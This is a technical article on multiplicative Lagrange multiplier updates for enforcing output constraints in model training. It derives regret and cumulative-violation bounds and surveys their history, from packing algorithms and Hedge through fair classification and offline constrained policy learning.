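# Multiplicative Lagrange multiplier updates for enforcing constraints on model outputs, and bounds on total violation

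## Constraints on outputs, multipliers and the multiplicative update

Developers of a language model usually want its outputs to score well on some measure of usefulness while staying within a limit, such as a ban on a certain kind of text. Constrained training discourages violations by subtracting a penalty from the model's score. The weight on this penalty is called the Lagrange multiplier, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how often violations still occur. Most trainers adjust it by addition, raising the weight by an amount proportional to the violation. The multiplicative update, or exponentiated-gradient rule, instead multiplies the weight by a factor that grows with the violation. The rule comes from online learning, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies decisions made over many rounds without assuming anything about the next round. Most of what mathematicians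 have proved about how much violation accumulates during training also comes from online learning.

### One ban, two constraints

Take an assistant that must not output the home address of a private person. Write x for a prompt, y for an output, and π for the model, understood as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output once the prompt is fixed. Let the cost c(x, y) be 1 if the output contains such an address and 0 if it does not. Most people would state the ban as a per-output constraint:

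c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every output y that the model can produce.

An average constraint asks for less. It limits the expected cost over prompts and outputs to a tolerance ε:

g(π) = E[c(x, y)] − ε ≤ 0.

Here g is the constraint function, which is positive when the model violates the constraint. With ε = 0.01, the average constraint permits ten thousand addresses in a million outputs, wherever they fall. A model that leaks at random one time in a hundred satisfies it, and so does one that gives out an address every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The second model is much worse if someone can find those prompts. The per-output constraint rules out both models, along with any model that leaks once in a million outputs.

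An average constraint is even looser when costs are graded. If a learned scorer gives harmful outputs a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, an average of zero or less allows one output at +9 for every nine at −1. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote their goal as a per-output constraint on a score of this type, then replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has no straightforward way to guarantee that every output is safe. Sampling can't guarantee this either. A batch of outputs gives a fair estimate of an average, but no finite batch can show that the leak rate is zero. Three hundred clean outputs in a row show only that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

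### A price on violations

Trainers also want the model to stay close to the base model, the one they had before constrained training began, since a learned measure of reward is reliable only for text somewhat like the text used to fit it. Drift measures the distance. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model's output distribution from the base model's:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = E[ln(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))],

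where the expectation runs over prompts and over the trained model's own outputs. Drift is zero when the two models agree everywhere. An output that the trained model produces twice as often as the base model contributes ln 2, about 0.69, each time it appears.

The trainer's problem is then to maximise expected reward minus β times drift, subject to g(π) ≤ 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states it in this form, with the name "safety budget" for the tolerance. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective at a price λ ≥ 0:

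L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_base) − λ·g(π).

A game between two players shows why this enforces the constraint. One player chooses the model to maximise L, and the other chooses the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimise it. If the model has g > 0, the second player can lower L without limit by raising λ. If g ≤ 0, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which removes the penalty. The model player must therefore satisfy the constraint when it moves first. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the game in the opposite order, with λ chosen first and the model second. The two orders give the same value when the model player can choose any output distribution and at least one distribution has g < 0. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and training rarely finds the best one it can represent, so in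 practice the equivalence is an idealisation.

With the multiplier λ fixed, the model player has an ordinary training problem with reward r − λc. The exact solution multiplies each base probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the address example, a multiplier of λ divides the odds of a leak on any prompt by exp(λ/β), compared with a multiplier of zero. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the odds fall by a factor of about 7.4.

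With the model fixed, L depends on the multiplier λ only through −λ·g, so the player choosing λ raises it when g is positive and lowers it when g is negative. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language-model training run that alternates between updating the multiplier and updating the model. When the expected cost exceeds its limit, the multiplier increases, which gives cost more weight in the next model update. The multiplier stays between zero and a preset ceiling.

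The same alternation is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ), the best value of L that any model can reach at multiplier λ. D is convex, and its slope at λ is −g for the model that is best at that λ, so changing λ in proportion to the violation moves it downhill on D. The descent ends either at λ = 0, where the constraint does not lower the best achievable objective, or at a positive λ where g is zero and the finished model uses its whole tolerance. A trainer who sets ε = 0.01 and ends with a positive λ should therefore expect a leak rate of 1%.

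### Adding up over rounds

Online learning treats such a process as T rounds. In round t the learner commits to a choice π_t, and only then sees the loss f_t and the constraint function g_t for that round, both of which may change from one round to the next. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed choice in a stated comparison class Π:

Regret = Σ f_t(π_t) − min over π in Π of Σ f_t(π).

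Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls an algorithm "no-regret" when this gap grows more slowly than T, so that the average gap per round goes to zero or below. The losses can still be high if the best fixed choice also does badly. A bound means little without its comparison class. Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, compare mainly with fixed choices that satisfy the constraint in every round. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, compare with the best permitted choice in each round, which is a harder test.

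Violation needs its own total, and there are two natural ones:

net violation = Σ g_t(π_t)

cumulative constraint violation (CCV) = Σ max(0, g_t(π_t)).

Safe rounds cancel unsafe ones in net violation. Yuan and Lamperski objected to this in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (2018) and instead bounded the sum of the squared positive parts of the constraint values. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) studied the unsquared sum, the cumulative constraint violation (CCV). Guo and colleagues give an example in which the constraint value is −1,000 in the first round and +1 in each of the next thousand. Net violation never rises above zero, but the learner violates the constraint in every round after the first, so CCV is 1,000.

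Cancellation is harmless for some resources, such as a monthly budget, where someone who overspends on Tuesday can make it up on Wednesday. For such cases, Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, defines an intermediate measure, the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. On the alternating sequence −1, +1, −1, +1, …, the final total is 0, the worst run is 1, and the sum of positive parts is T/2. Aggarwal also warns that the abbreviation CCV has two meanings. He uses it for the positive part of the final total, while several earlier papers use it, as defined above, for the sum of positive parts, so "CCV" bounds from different papers may not measure the same quantity.

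The word "hard" can also mislead. Online-learning researchers call CCV "hard constraint violation" because safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones. In ordinary usage, a hard constraint is one that every output satisfies, and a small CCV is a much weaker guarantee. If a theorem bounds CCV by √T, the total violation over 10,000 rounds can reach 100, which could mean a violation of 1 in each of 100 rounds or 0.01 in every round. Hamoud and colleagues say of earlier work in their field that a slowly growing total still allows individual rounds to be unsafe, and that safety in every round is a much stricter requirement.

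Language models add another layer of averaging, because g_t in one round is typically an expectation over outputs. Even a CCV of zero would mean only that the leak rate stayed within its tolerance in every round, and the model could still have leaked addresses in each one.

A bound on total violation over training also bounds the violation of a deployed model if the constraint is the same in every round and the trainer keeps all T versions of the model, answering each prompt with one picked at random. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the versions' expected costs, so its violation is the net violation divided by T. A bound of order √T on the total therefore becomes a bound of order 1/√T on the mixture. The argument gives no such guarantee for the last version alone.

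### Three rules for moving the price

Let η be the step size and g the most recently measured violation. Three update rules are in use, and the table shows the multiplier each one produces after ten rounds at η = 0.5. The violation is held constant, as if the model did not react to the multiplier. A value of g = +0.2 corresponds to a leak rate of 21% against a tolerance of 1%. A value of g = −0.2 represents a run of safe rounds and requires a graded measure of leaks or a larger tolerance.

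| Rule | New price | From λ = 1, g = +0.2 | From λ = 1, g = −0.2 | From λ = 0.1, g = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | max(0, λ + ηg) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Multiplicative | λ·exp(ηg) | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Log-gradient | λ·exp(ηλg) | 9.7 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

The additive update is standard. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives it in this form, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* describes it as the usual choice for language models too. Dai and colleagues use the log-gradient update in their training recipe.

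All three rules come from one recipe. The price player wants to make λ·g large, but the measured g is only a snapshot, since the model will change once the price does. So the player maximises the gain minus a charge for moving far from the old price λ_t:

λ_{t+1} = the λ ≥ 0 that maximises λ·g − (1/η)·distance(λ, λ_t).

Orabona derives a whole family of online algorithms from steps of this kind (for a loss to be minimised, so with the sign of g reversed), replacing each loss by its linear approximation. Here the approximation is exact for a fixed model, because the Lagrangian is already linear in λ. Everything then depends on the distance. Half the squared difference, (λ − λ_t)²/2, gives λ_t + ηg, cut off at zero: the additive update. For the multiplicative update, take the generalised KL divergence, which extends the usual KL divergence from probabilities to any non-negative numbers:

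distance(λ, λ_t) = λ·ln(λ/λ_t) − λ + λ_t.

Its derivative with respect to λ is ln(λ/λ_t). Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

g − (1/η)·ln(λ/λ_t) = 0, and so λ_{t+1} = λ_t·exp(ηg).

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. It is positive whenever λ_t is, so the rule needs no cut-off at zero. A multiplier that starts at zero stays there, so the trainer must choose a positive starting value. Proofs of the regret bound for exponentiated gradient use the same distance to measure progress.

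The log-gradient update is easy to mistake for the multiplicative one because both add a term to ln λ, and *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) describes exponentiated gradient as gradient descent "in the log space". The multiplicative rule adds η times the derivative of λg with respect to λ, which is ηg. The log-gradient rule uses the derivative with respect to ln λ instead, which by the chain rule is λg, so it adds ηλg. For small steps, λ changes by about ηg under the additive rule, ηλg under the multiplicative rule and ηλ²g under the log-gradient rule.

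The extra factor of λ explains the table. Starting from 1, the log-gradient multiplier grows faster as it gets larger. It passes 9.7 in round ten, reaches about 26 in round eleven and exceeds 300 in round twelve, when the multiplier under the multiplicative rule has reached only 3.3. Starting from 0.1, the log-gradient multiplier grows more slowly than the other and barely moves in ten rounds of steady violation. OmniSafe's documentation warns, for the additive rule, that a large starting value or step size tends to reduce reward and a small one tends to let violations through. The starting value matters a good deal more under the log-gradient rule.

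Whether λ = 1 is a suitable starting value depends on the scale of the reward, because λ has units of reward per unit of violation. If a trainer multiplies all rewards and β by ten, the right λ also grows tenfold. Under the multiplicative rule, multiplying the starting value by ten is enough to give the same run with the same η. Under the additive rule, η must also grow tenfold, and under the log-gradient rule it must shrink tenfold. This is a practical advantage of the multiplicative rule wherever the scale of the reward is arbitrary, as it is for most learned reward models.

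Applying the multiplicative rule T times turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum:

λ_{T+1} = λ_1·exp(η·Σ g_t) = (starting value)·exp(η·net violation so far).

Net violation therefore equals exactly (1/η)·ln(λ_{T+1}/λ_1), so it can be computed from the multiplier's initial and current values. If the multiplier starts at 1 with η = 0.5 and ends no higher than 100, net violation is at most about 9.2. With the same numbers, the corresponding argument for the additive rule gives a weaker bound of (100 − 1)/0.5 = 198, although equal step sizes are not a fair comparison because they have different units in the two rules. Both bounds require showing that the multiplier stays below 100 without being clipped. If the trainer clips it at a ceiling, violations that occur at the ceiling no longer raise λ, and the identity fails.

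The exponent contains net violation, so safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones. On the sequence of Guo and colleagues, −1000 followed by a thousand ones, the multiplicative rule with η = 0.5 scales the multiplier by exp(−500) in the first round. That makes it practically zero, and it needs all thousand unsafe rounds to return to its starting value. The additive rule does better here because it stops the multiplier at zero, discards the rest of the surplus, and then raises the multiplier by 0.5 in each unsafe round. A trainer could put max(0, g) in the exponent instead, so that the multiplier tracks CCV, but then the multiplier could never decrease.

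### Tolerance, Slater margin and tightening margin

The literature uses "slack" for three different quantities, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

The tolerance ε is part of the requirement and sets the violation rate or expected cost that the average constraint permits. The corresponding setting in OmniSafe is "cost_limit", described there as the tolerance of constraint violation. Raising ε allows more violations in the finished model.

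The Slater margin ξ is a property of the problem, and the trainer may not even know it. It is the amount by which some available choice satisfies the constraint strictly, so that g(π₀) ≤ −ξ for some π₀. Slater's condition, named after the mathematician Morton Slater, requires ξ to be positive. The margin matters because it limits how high the right price can be. Write J(π) for expected reward minus β times drift, π* for the best permitted model and λ* for the best price. When the two orders of play agree, D(λ*) equals J(π*). It is also at least L(π₀, λ*), which is at least J(π₀) + λ*·ξ. Hence

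λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π₀)) / ξ.

Hamoud and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which the largest slope of the loss times the width of the decision set is divided by the margin.

The trainer chooses a tightening margin d and imposes g + d ≤ 0, but still judges the result by the original constraint, g ≤ 0. In the setting of Hamoud and colleagues, the constraint can shift by at most δ between rounds, and the learner knows only the previous round's version. Satisfying that version by a margin of δ guarantees that the current one holds. Dai and colleagues add a constant d to the expected cost for a looser purpose, to control how often harmful outputs occur.

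All three interact in the address example. A model that refuses every request never leaks, so with ε = 0.01 it satisfies the average constraint by a margin of 0.01. No model can do better, because a leak rate cannot be negative, and the Slater margin therefore equals the tolerance. If J(π*) exceeds the refusing model's J by 0.5, the optimal multiplier is at most 50. Tightening the constraint by d = 0.004 lowers the target leak rate to 0.6% and the margin to 0.006, and the same calculation then gives an upper bound of about 83. At ε = 0 the margin is zero, and the formula no longer gives an upper bound on the multiplier.

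## 1995 to 2019: multiplicative updates become a way to solve constrained learning problems

Most specifications contain several constraints, such as no home addresses, no working malware, and no drug doses without a warning. Each constraint needs its own multiplier. The multiplicative rule is good at dividing a limited total weight among many constraints, and its first users in optimisation adopted it for this purpose, on problems that involved no learning.

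### Packing problems and prediction problems

In *Fast Approximation Algorithms for Fractional Packing and Covering Problems*, Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos (1995) developed a fast method for approximately solving a class of resource problems. A packing problem fits activities under capacity limits, as when several goods share the links of a network. A covering problem sets minimum amounts. Until then, only general linear-programming techniques could handle the whole class. Their method gave each constraint a weight, solved the easier problem defined by those weights, adjusted the weights and repeated. It improved the best known running times by orders of magnitude for scheduling jobs on unrelated machines, for cutting stock and for computing a standard lower bound for the travelling-salesman problem. Replacing constraints with weights was a classical idea, but this work added an analysis of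 how long the procedure takes.

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give a version for any system of m linear constraints A_i x ≥ b_i, with x in an easy convex set. In each round, a subroutine receives weights p_i that add up to one and looks for an x in that set that satisfies the weighted sum of the constraints. If no such x exists, the weights prove that the original system has no solution. Otherwise, the algorithm lowers the weights of the constraints that x satisfies with slack and raises the weights of those it violates. After a number of rounds proportional to ρ²·ln m/δ², the average of all the x's satisfies every constraint to within δ. The width ρ is the most by which any x returned by the subroutine can miss or overshoot a constraint.

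Learning theorists reached the same rule by studying prediction. Arora and colleagues trace its earliest use in machine learning to Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which learns a linear classifier by multiplying the weights of features. Littlestone and Warmuth then generalised it to advice from experts. Suppose n experts predict each morning whether a share price will rise. The algorithm follows the weighted majority, then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − η. It makes at most 2(1 + η) times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus 2·ln n/η. If η = 0.5 and the best expert errs ten times, the bound is 57 mistakes with a thousand experts and 85 with a million.

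*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) extended this from right-or-wrong predictions to the general problem of dividing a resource among options whose losses become known only afterwards. Its algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each weight by exp(−η·loss). Freund and Schapire also used the rule for boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) named exponentiated gradient and used it to predict numbers from a weighted sum of inputs. Compared with ordinary gradient descent, it did better when only a few of many inputs mattered.

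Arora and colleagues showed that most of these methods, along with others from game theory and computational geometry, are instances of one algorithm with one short analysis. To apply it to a constrained problem, one treats each constraint as an expert. The algorithm then gives the most weight to the most violated constraints, which is how Lagrange multipliers should behave, though it can seem backwards at first.

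### The regret of m weights

Each of the m constraints has a weight w_i that starts at 1, and W is the sum of the weights. In round t, the multiplier player puts the share p_{t,i} = w_i/W on constraint i. It then observes the violations g_{t,i}, which lie between −L and L (L is a fixed number, not the Lagrangian), and its gain is Σ_i p_{t,i}·g_{t,i}. It then multiplies each weight by exp(η·g_{t,i}). Because the player aims to maximize its gain, its regret is the total it would have gained by always putting everything on the constraint with the largest total violation, minus the total it did gain.

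The proof traps W between two bounds. No weight is negative, so W is at least as large as the weight of any one constraint k:

W_{T+1} ≥ exp(η·Σ_t g_{t,k}).

For the upper bound, look at the growth of W in one round:

W_{t+1}/W_t = Σ_i p_{t,i}·exp(η·g_{t,i}).

Let φ(s) be the logarithm of the right-hand side with s in place of η. Then φ(0) = 0, and the slope of φ at zero is the player's gain, Σ_i p_{t,i}·g_{t,i}. The second derivative at s is the variance of the violations under shares reweighted by exp(s·g_{t,i}). Numbers between −L and L have a variance of at most L², so Taylor's theorem gives

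ln(W_{t+1}/W_t) ≤ η·Σ_i p_{t,i}·g_{t,i} + η²L²/2.

Summing over T rounds, with W_1 = m, yields

ln W_{T+1} ≤ ln m + η·(total gain) + η²L²T/2.

Combine this with the lower bound and divide by η:

Σ_t g_{t,k} − (total gain) ≤ ln m/η + ηL²T/2.

A small step size makes the first term large, because the weights take too long to reach the worst constraint. A large one inflates the second term, because the weights overreact to each round. The two terms are equal, and their sum smallest, at

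η = (1/L)·√(2·ln m/T), where Regret ≤ L·√(2T·ln m).

With L = 1, twenty constraints and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.024 and the regret is at most 245, or 0.024 per round. Arora and colleagues use a looser bound on the exponential in their result for Hedge, which gives a regret bound of 2L·√(T·ln m), about 41% larger. The proof doesn't restrict where the violations come from, so they may even depend on the player's current weights. This matters below because a model changes during training in response to the multipliers on its constraints.

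The number of constraints, m, affects the bound only through the initial total weight, W_1 = m. The worst constraint starts with 1/m of that weight. Because its weight grows exponentially with its violation, it matches the combined weight of the others once its accumulated violation exceeds each of theirs by about (ln m)/η. Going from 10 constraints to 10,000 doubles the regret bound and quadruples the number of rounds needed for a given average regret.

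With additive updates, regret grows faster with the number of constraints, m. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gives regret of order √(T·ln m) for exponentiated gradient and √(mT) for online gradient descent. The √m arises because the bound for gradient descent depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of violations, which can reach L·√m when every constraint is off by L. Going from 10 constraints to 10,000 multiplies this bound by about 32, and the number of rounds needed for the same average regret by 1,000. With a single constraint, both rules have regret of order √T, so the logarithm is no reason to prefer multiplicative updates. The regret bounds also leave out the work of measuring all m violations in every round.

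### From regret to feasibility

Now let a model respond to the prices. As before, J(π) is expected reward minus β times drift, and the trainer wants to maximise it subject to g_i(π) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m. The regret bound is about shares that add up to one, whereas multipliers can be any non-negative numbers. The remedy is to cap their total at B and set

λ_i = B·w_i/(1 + w_1 + … + w_m).

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a dummy constraint whose violation is always zero, so its weight never changes. The dummy constraint takes the share of B not assigned to the real constraints, which lets their multipliers add up to less than B. Without it, they would always add up to B, and the trainer would have to apply the full penalty weight even when the model easily satisfied every constraint.

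With one constraint, the formula multiplies λ/(B − λ) by exp(ηg) in each round. This is nearly the plain multiplicative update while λ is far below B, but the multiplier levels off close to B. With this smooth ceiling, the logarithm of the ratio between a constraint's multiplier and the dummy's share always equals η times that constraint's net violation so far. A hard ceiling breaks this link between the multiplier and net violation.

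In each round, the model player finds the π_t that maximises J(π) − Σ_i λ_{t,i}·g_i(π), which is its best response to the current weights λ_{t,i}. The trainer then measures the violations g_i(π_t) and updates the weights by the multiplicative rule. At the end, the trainer deploys the random mixture of all T models. The mixture's reward and violations are exactly the averages over the models, and its drift is at most their average drift because KL divergence is convex.

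Let π* be the best model that satisfies every constraint. At the prices of round t, π_t does at least as well as π*, and π* has no positive violation, so

J(π_t) − Σ_i λ_{t,i}·g_i(π_t) ≥ J(π*).

Write J̄ for the average of J(π_t), ḡ_i for the average violation of constraint i, and P for the average penalty Σ_i λ_{t,i}·g_i(π_t). Averaging over rounds gives J̄ − P ≥ J(π*). The regret bound, with m + 1 weights and everything scaled up by B, adds that for any fixed multipliers whose total is at most B,

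Σ_i λ_i·ḡ_i − P ≤ ν, where ν = B·(ln(m+1)/(ηT) + ηL²/2).

Two choices of fixed multipliers finish the argument. Setting them all to zero gives P ≥ −ν, so J̄ ≥ J(π*) − ν, and the mixture is within ν of the best permitted model. Putting all of B on the most violated constraint k gives B·ḡ_k ≤ P + ν ≤ J̄ − J(π*) + ν. If no model can beat π* by more than Δ, then

ḡ_k ≤ Δ/B + ln(m+1)/(ηT) + ηL²/2.

The Δ/B term comes from the cap. If violating a constraint raises J by more than the largest penalty the trainer can apply, the model will keep violating it, and extra rounds don't help. The other two terms depend on η and T. With the best step size they add up to L·√(2·ln(m+1)/T), and the bound on the shortfall in J is B times that sum. Doubling B halves the Δ/B term, but it takes four times as many rounds to keep the same bound on the shortfall.

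The Δ/B term disappears if B exceeds the total Λ* of the optimal multipliers. At those multipliers no model scores above J(π*), provided Slater's condition holds and the trainer allows mixtures. Averaging this over the π_t gives J̄ − J(π*) ≤ Λ*·ḡ_k whenever ḡ_k is positive. Substituting it into the inequality for B·ḡ_k leaves

ḡ_k ≤ ν/(B − Λ*),

which goes to zero as T grows. In the address example, the Slater margin put the optimal multiplier at 50 or less. With B = 100, the average violation is then at most 2L·√(2·ln 2/T). To guarantee an average leak rate below 2%, against a tolerance of 1%, this bound asks for about 55,000 rounds, each of which trains a model to its optimum. Nobody trains language models that way. The bound is useful for how it ties B, η and T together, and much less so as a forecast of training time.

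### Why the guarantee covers the mixture

Every inequality above concerns an average over rounds, and the final model can be far from that average. Suppose the trainer can choose between only two models. The helpful one has J = 0.9 and leaks an address on 3% of prompts. The other refuses everything, so it has J = 0 and never leaks. With a tolerance of 1%, their violations are +0.02 and −0.01. The helpful model is the best response when the multiplier is below 30, and the refusing model is when it is above 30. The multiplier therefore rises past 30, falls back and rises again, and over a long run the helpful model is the best response in about a third of the rounds. The mixture of models across rounds leaks on 1% of prompts and has J = 0.3, the highest J of any mixture of the two that meets the tolerance. But the last model trained either leaks at three times the tolerance or refuses every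 request, and no fixed multiplier would produce anything in between.

With a drift penalty, the exact best response changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping. Whether the last model converges still depends on the step size and needs a separate proof.

### Fair classification

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this construction into a method for training classifiers under fairness constraints, concentrating on two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, such as each race or sex. Equalised odds requires equal rates across groups only among people with the same true label, so it always allows a perfect classifier, which demographic parity can rule out. Each equality is written as two inequalities, which gives 2 constraints per group for demographic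 parity and 4 for equalised odds.

Finding the best response is an ordinary learning problem. If one group's rate of positive predictions is too high, its multiplier adds a penalty to every further positive prediction in that group. Any learner that accepts weighted examples can minimise the resulting total, even if it wasn't designed for fairness. As in the two-model example, a single classifier is always among the best responses, so the method can train single classifiers and return a randomised classifier that picks one of them for each prediction.

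After each round the algorithm computes how much either player could gain by deviating from the averages so far, and it stops once that gain is at most ν, which can happen well before the worst-case number of rounds. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier's error is within 2ν of the best fair classifier's and that it exceeds each fairness limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, in both cases plus sampling error. The 1 corresponds to Δ, since an error rate lies between 0 and 1. For most families of classifiers, the sampling error for a group shrinks with the square root of its size, so the guarantee for a group of 100 people is about ten times looser than for a group of 10,000, regardless of the optimiser. To keep the optimisation error below the sampling error, B must grow like √n for n training examples, and the worst-case number of rounds then grows like n². If the fairness definitions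 imposed contradict one another, no classifier satisfies them all, so there is nothing to compare the result with and the guarantee is vacuous.

They tested the method on four data sets, training on 75% of the examples and measuring error and unfairness on the rest.

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 a year | Gender; gender and race in a second run |
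| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

The base learners were logistic regression and boosted decision trees, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues compared exponentiated gradient with a method that adjusts a finished classifier's outputs and, for demographic parity, with two that reweight or relabel the training data. Exponentiated gradient matched or beat all of them, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left substantial disparity. Adjusting the outputs removed disparity almost entirely, but sometimes with a higher error rate, and it requires each person's group when the classifier is in use. Almost every method reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the relative rise in error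 was largest.

Some users cannot accept a randomised classifier. For them, Agarwal and colleagues tried a grid of fixed multipliers, trained one classifier for each and kept the one with the preferred trade-off. On test data this did nearly as well as the randomised classifier. But the grid gains a dimension with almost every added constraint. With four groups, it needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they judged too computationally demanding. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the original method from two classes to several.

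### Policies from logged data

Le and colleagues applied the scheme to sequential decisions, where a policy chooses an action in each state and costs build up over time. Their learner cannot try out actions and has only a log of past behaviour, possibly from policies that broke the constraints. They compute the best response with fitted Q iteration, which estimates the long-run cost of each action by repeated regression on the logged steps. That cost includes a penalty for each constraint, weighted by its multiplier.

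Measuring the violations is harder here than in classification, where one can run the new classifier over the training data. A new policy visits states in different proportions from those in the logged data, so Le and colleagues had to estimate its violations with fitted Q evaluation. Both the multiplier update and the final check that the policy is acceptable use these estimates. If the estimates are too low, the multipliers will be too low, and the check won't reveal the error.

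One experiment used an 8×8 frozen lake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The log held 5,000 runs of a shortest-path policy with random mistakes added. Le and colleagues limited the cost of falling into holes to 0.1, roughly three quarters of the logged policy's cost. The learned policy stayed within the limit throughout testing, and its main cost converged to that of a policy trained by direct interaction without a constraint.

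Their harder test was a car-racing simulator with raw pixels as input and 12 possible actions. The logged data contained about 1,500 runs and 94,000 steps. One constraint limited braking and the other limited distance from the centre of the lane, both at 75% of the level of an unconstrained racing policy. Both constraints conflict with speed, since a fast driver cuts corners and brakes often. The mixture violated the braking limit for several rounds, then satisfied both limits while its driving performance kept improving. Its final performance on the main objective was comparable to the unconstrained policy's. Le and colleagues also ran a standard regularised method once, with the multipliers fixed at the values their algorithm had found. The resulting policy drove well but did not satisfy the constraints acceptably. We would expect this from the two-model example, but the method also used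 a different kind of policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

The update printed in the paper has a minus sign in the exponent where it should have a plus, so it would lower the multiplier on a violated constraint. The final theorem is also weaker than the surrounding text suggests. Its bound on each constraint includes the term 2(C + BG + ω)/B, where C and G are the largest one-step values of the objective and the constraints and ω is the stopping gap. That term never falls below 2G, however large B is. On the frozen lake G is 1, so the term is at least 2 and the bound is too loose to be useful for a limit of 0.1. The experiments are better evidence that the constraints hold.

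Later work uses the same scheme with a different learner. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) applies it to agents that see only part of their surroundings, such as a warehouse robot that must avoid hazardous areas throughout a run. An off-the-shelf planner supplies the policies, no-regret learning sets the multiplier, and the robot draws one policy at random before it starts. The constraint applies on average across runs, requiring the probability of a fully compliant run to stay above a threshold.

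### Softmax multipliers in motion planning

A recent planner for self-driving cars uses multipliers of almost the same form. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) set the weights on progress and on several safety costs with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The score for progress is fixed, so it acts like the dummy constraint with B = 1, except that its weight also applies to the reward for progress. The update differs in that it follows the gradient with respect to the scores, so each safety score moves by its multiplier times the gap between its violation and the weighted average. The extra factor of the multiplier slows recovery when the multiplier is small, as in the log-gradient update. Nie and colleagues describe the result as a bounded stand-in for a penalty on the worst violation, and state that it does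 not guarantee that the planner satisfies every safety constraint.

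## 2009 to 2022: what additive multipliers could guarantee about total violation

The guarantee for a random mixture of models assumed that the constraints never change and that the model trains to its optimum in every round. An online learner can assume neither. It picks π_t from a simple convex set, such as a ball or the set of all output distributions, before it sees that round's loss and constraint, and then adjusts its choice and its multiplier by a small step. Between 2009 and 2022, researchers worked out how low a learner can keep regret and total violation at the same time in this setting, nearly always with additive multipliers.

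Their theorems assume convex losses and constraints. Expected cost and drift are convex in the output distribution but generally not in the weights of a neural network, so for language models the bounds apply only to an idealised learner.

### A benchmark that no learner can match

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that a learner cannot always match the best fixed choice that, in hindsight, would have met an average constraint. Their proof uses a game in which the learner picks a row while an opponent picks a column, and the learner must keep its long-run average penalty at or below zero.

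| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Bottom | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Top always gives a higher reward, but it incurs a positive penalty whenever the opponent plays Right. The opponent plays Right until Top makes up at most 3/4 of the learner's moves so far, then plays Left for as many rounds as it just played Right, and repeats the cycle. If Top's share never falls to 3/4, the opponent plays Right forever and the learner's average penalty ends up at 1/2 or more. If it does fall that low, Top's share is still at most 7/8 at the end of the cycle, so the learner has earned at most 7/8 per round. By then the opponent has played Left and Right equally often, so playing Top throughout would have earned 1 per round with an average penalty of zero. Regret is therefore at least 1/8 of the number of rounds at the end of every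 cycle.

The learner can't know whether later safe rounds will offset the violations it commits now. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, describe a version of this problem with a simple budget. A buyer has T/2 to spend over T rounds, on an item that costs 1 and is worth 1/2 during the first half. In the second half the item is worth either 1 (the good case) or nothing (the bad case). The best fixed strategy earns 3T/8 in the good case, by buying with probability 1/2 in every round, and T/4 in the bad case, by buying from the start until the money runs out. However much the buyer spends in the first half, she earns at least T/16 less than the best fixed strategy in one of the two cases.

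Most later work avoids the problem by comparing the learner only with fixed choices that satisfy g_t ≤ 0 in every round. It does this because the proofs require the sum Σ λ_t·g_t(π*) to be at most zero for the benchmark π*. That holds when π* meets the constraint in every round, since each term is then at most zero whatever the value of λ_t. But if π* meets the constraint only in total, an opponent can make g_t(π*) positive when λ_t is high and negative when λ_t is low, and the sum can become large.

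This restriction lowers the benchmark a great deal. In the game above, a fixed mix of rows that is safe in every round can play Top at most half the time, and it earns only 1/4 per round over full cycles. Mannor and colleagues give a strategy that guarantees 1/2 in the long run when Left and Right are equally common, so a learner can beat the benchmark used in later theorems.

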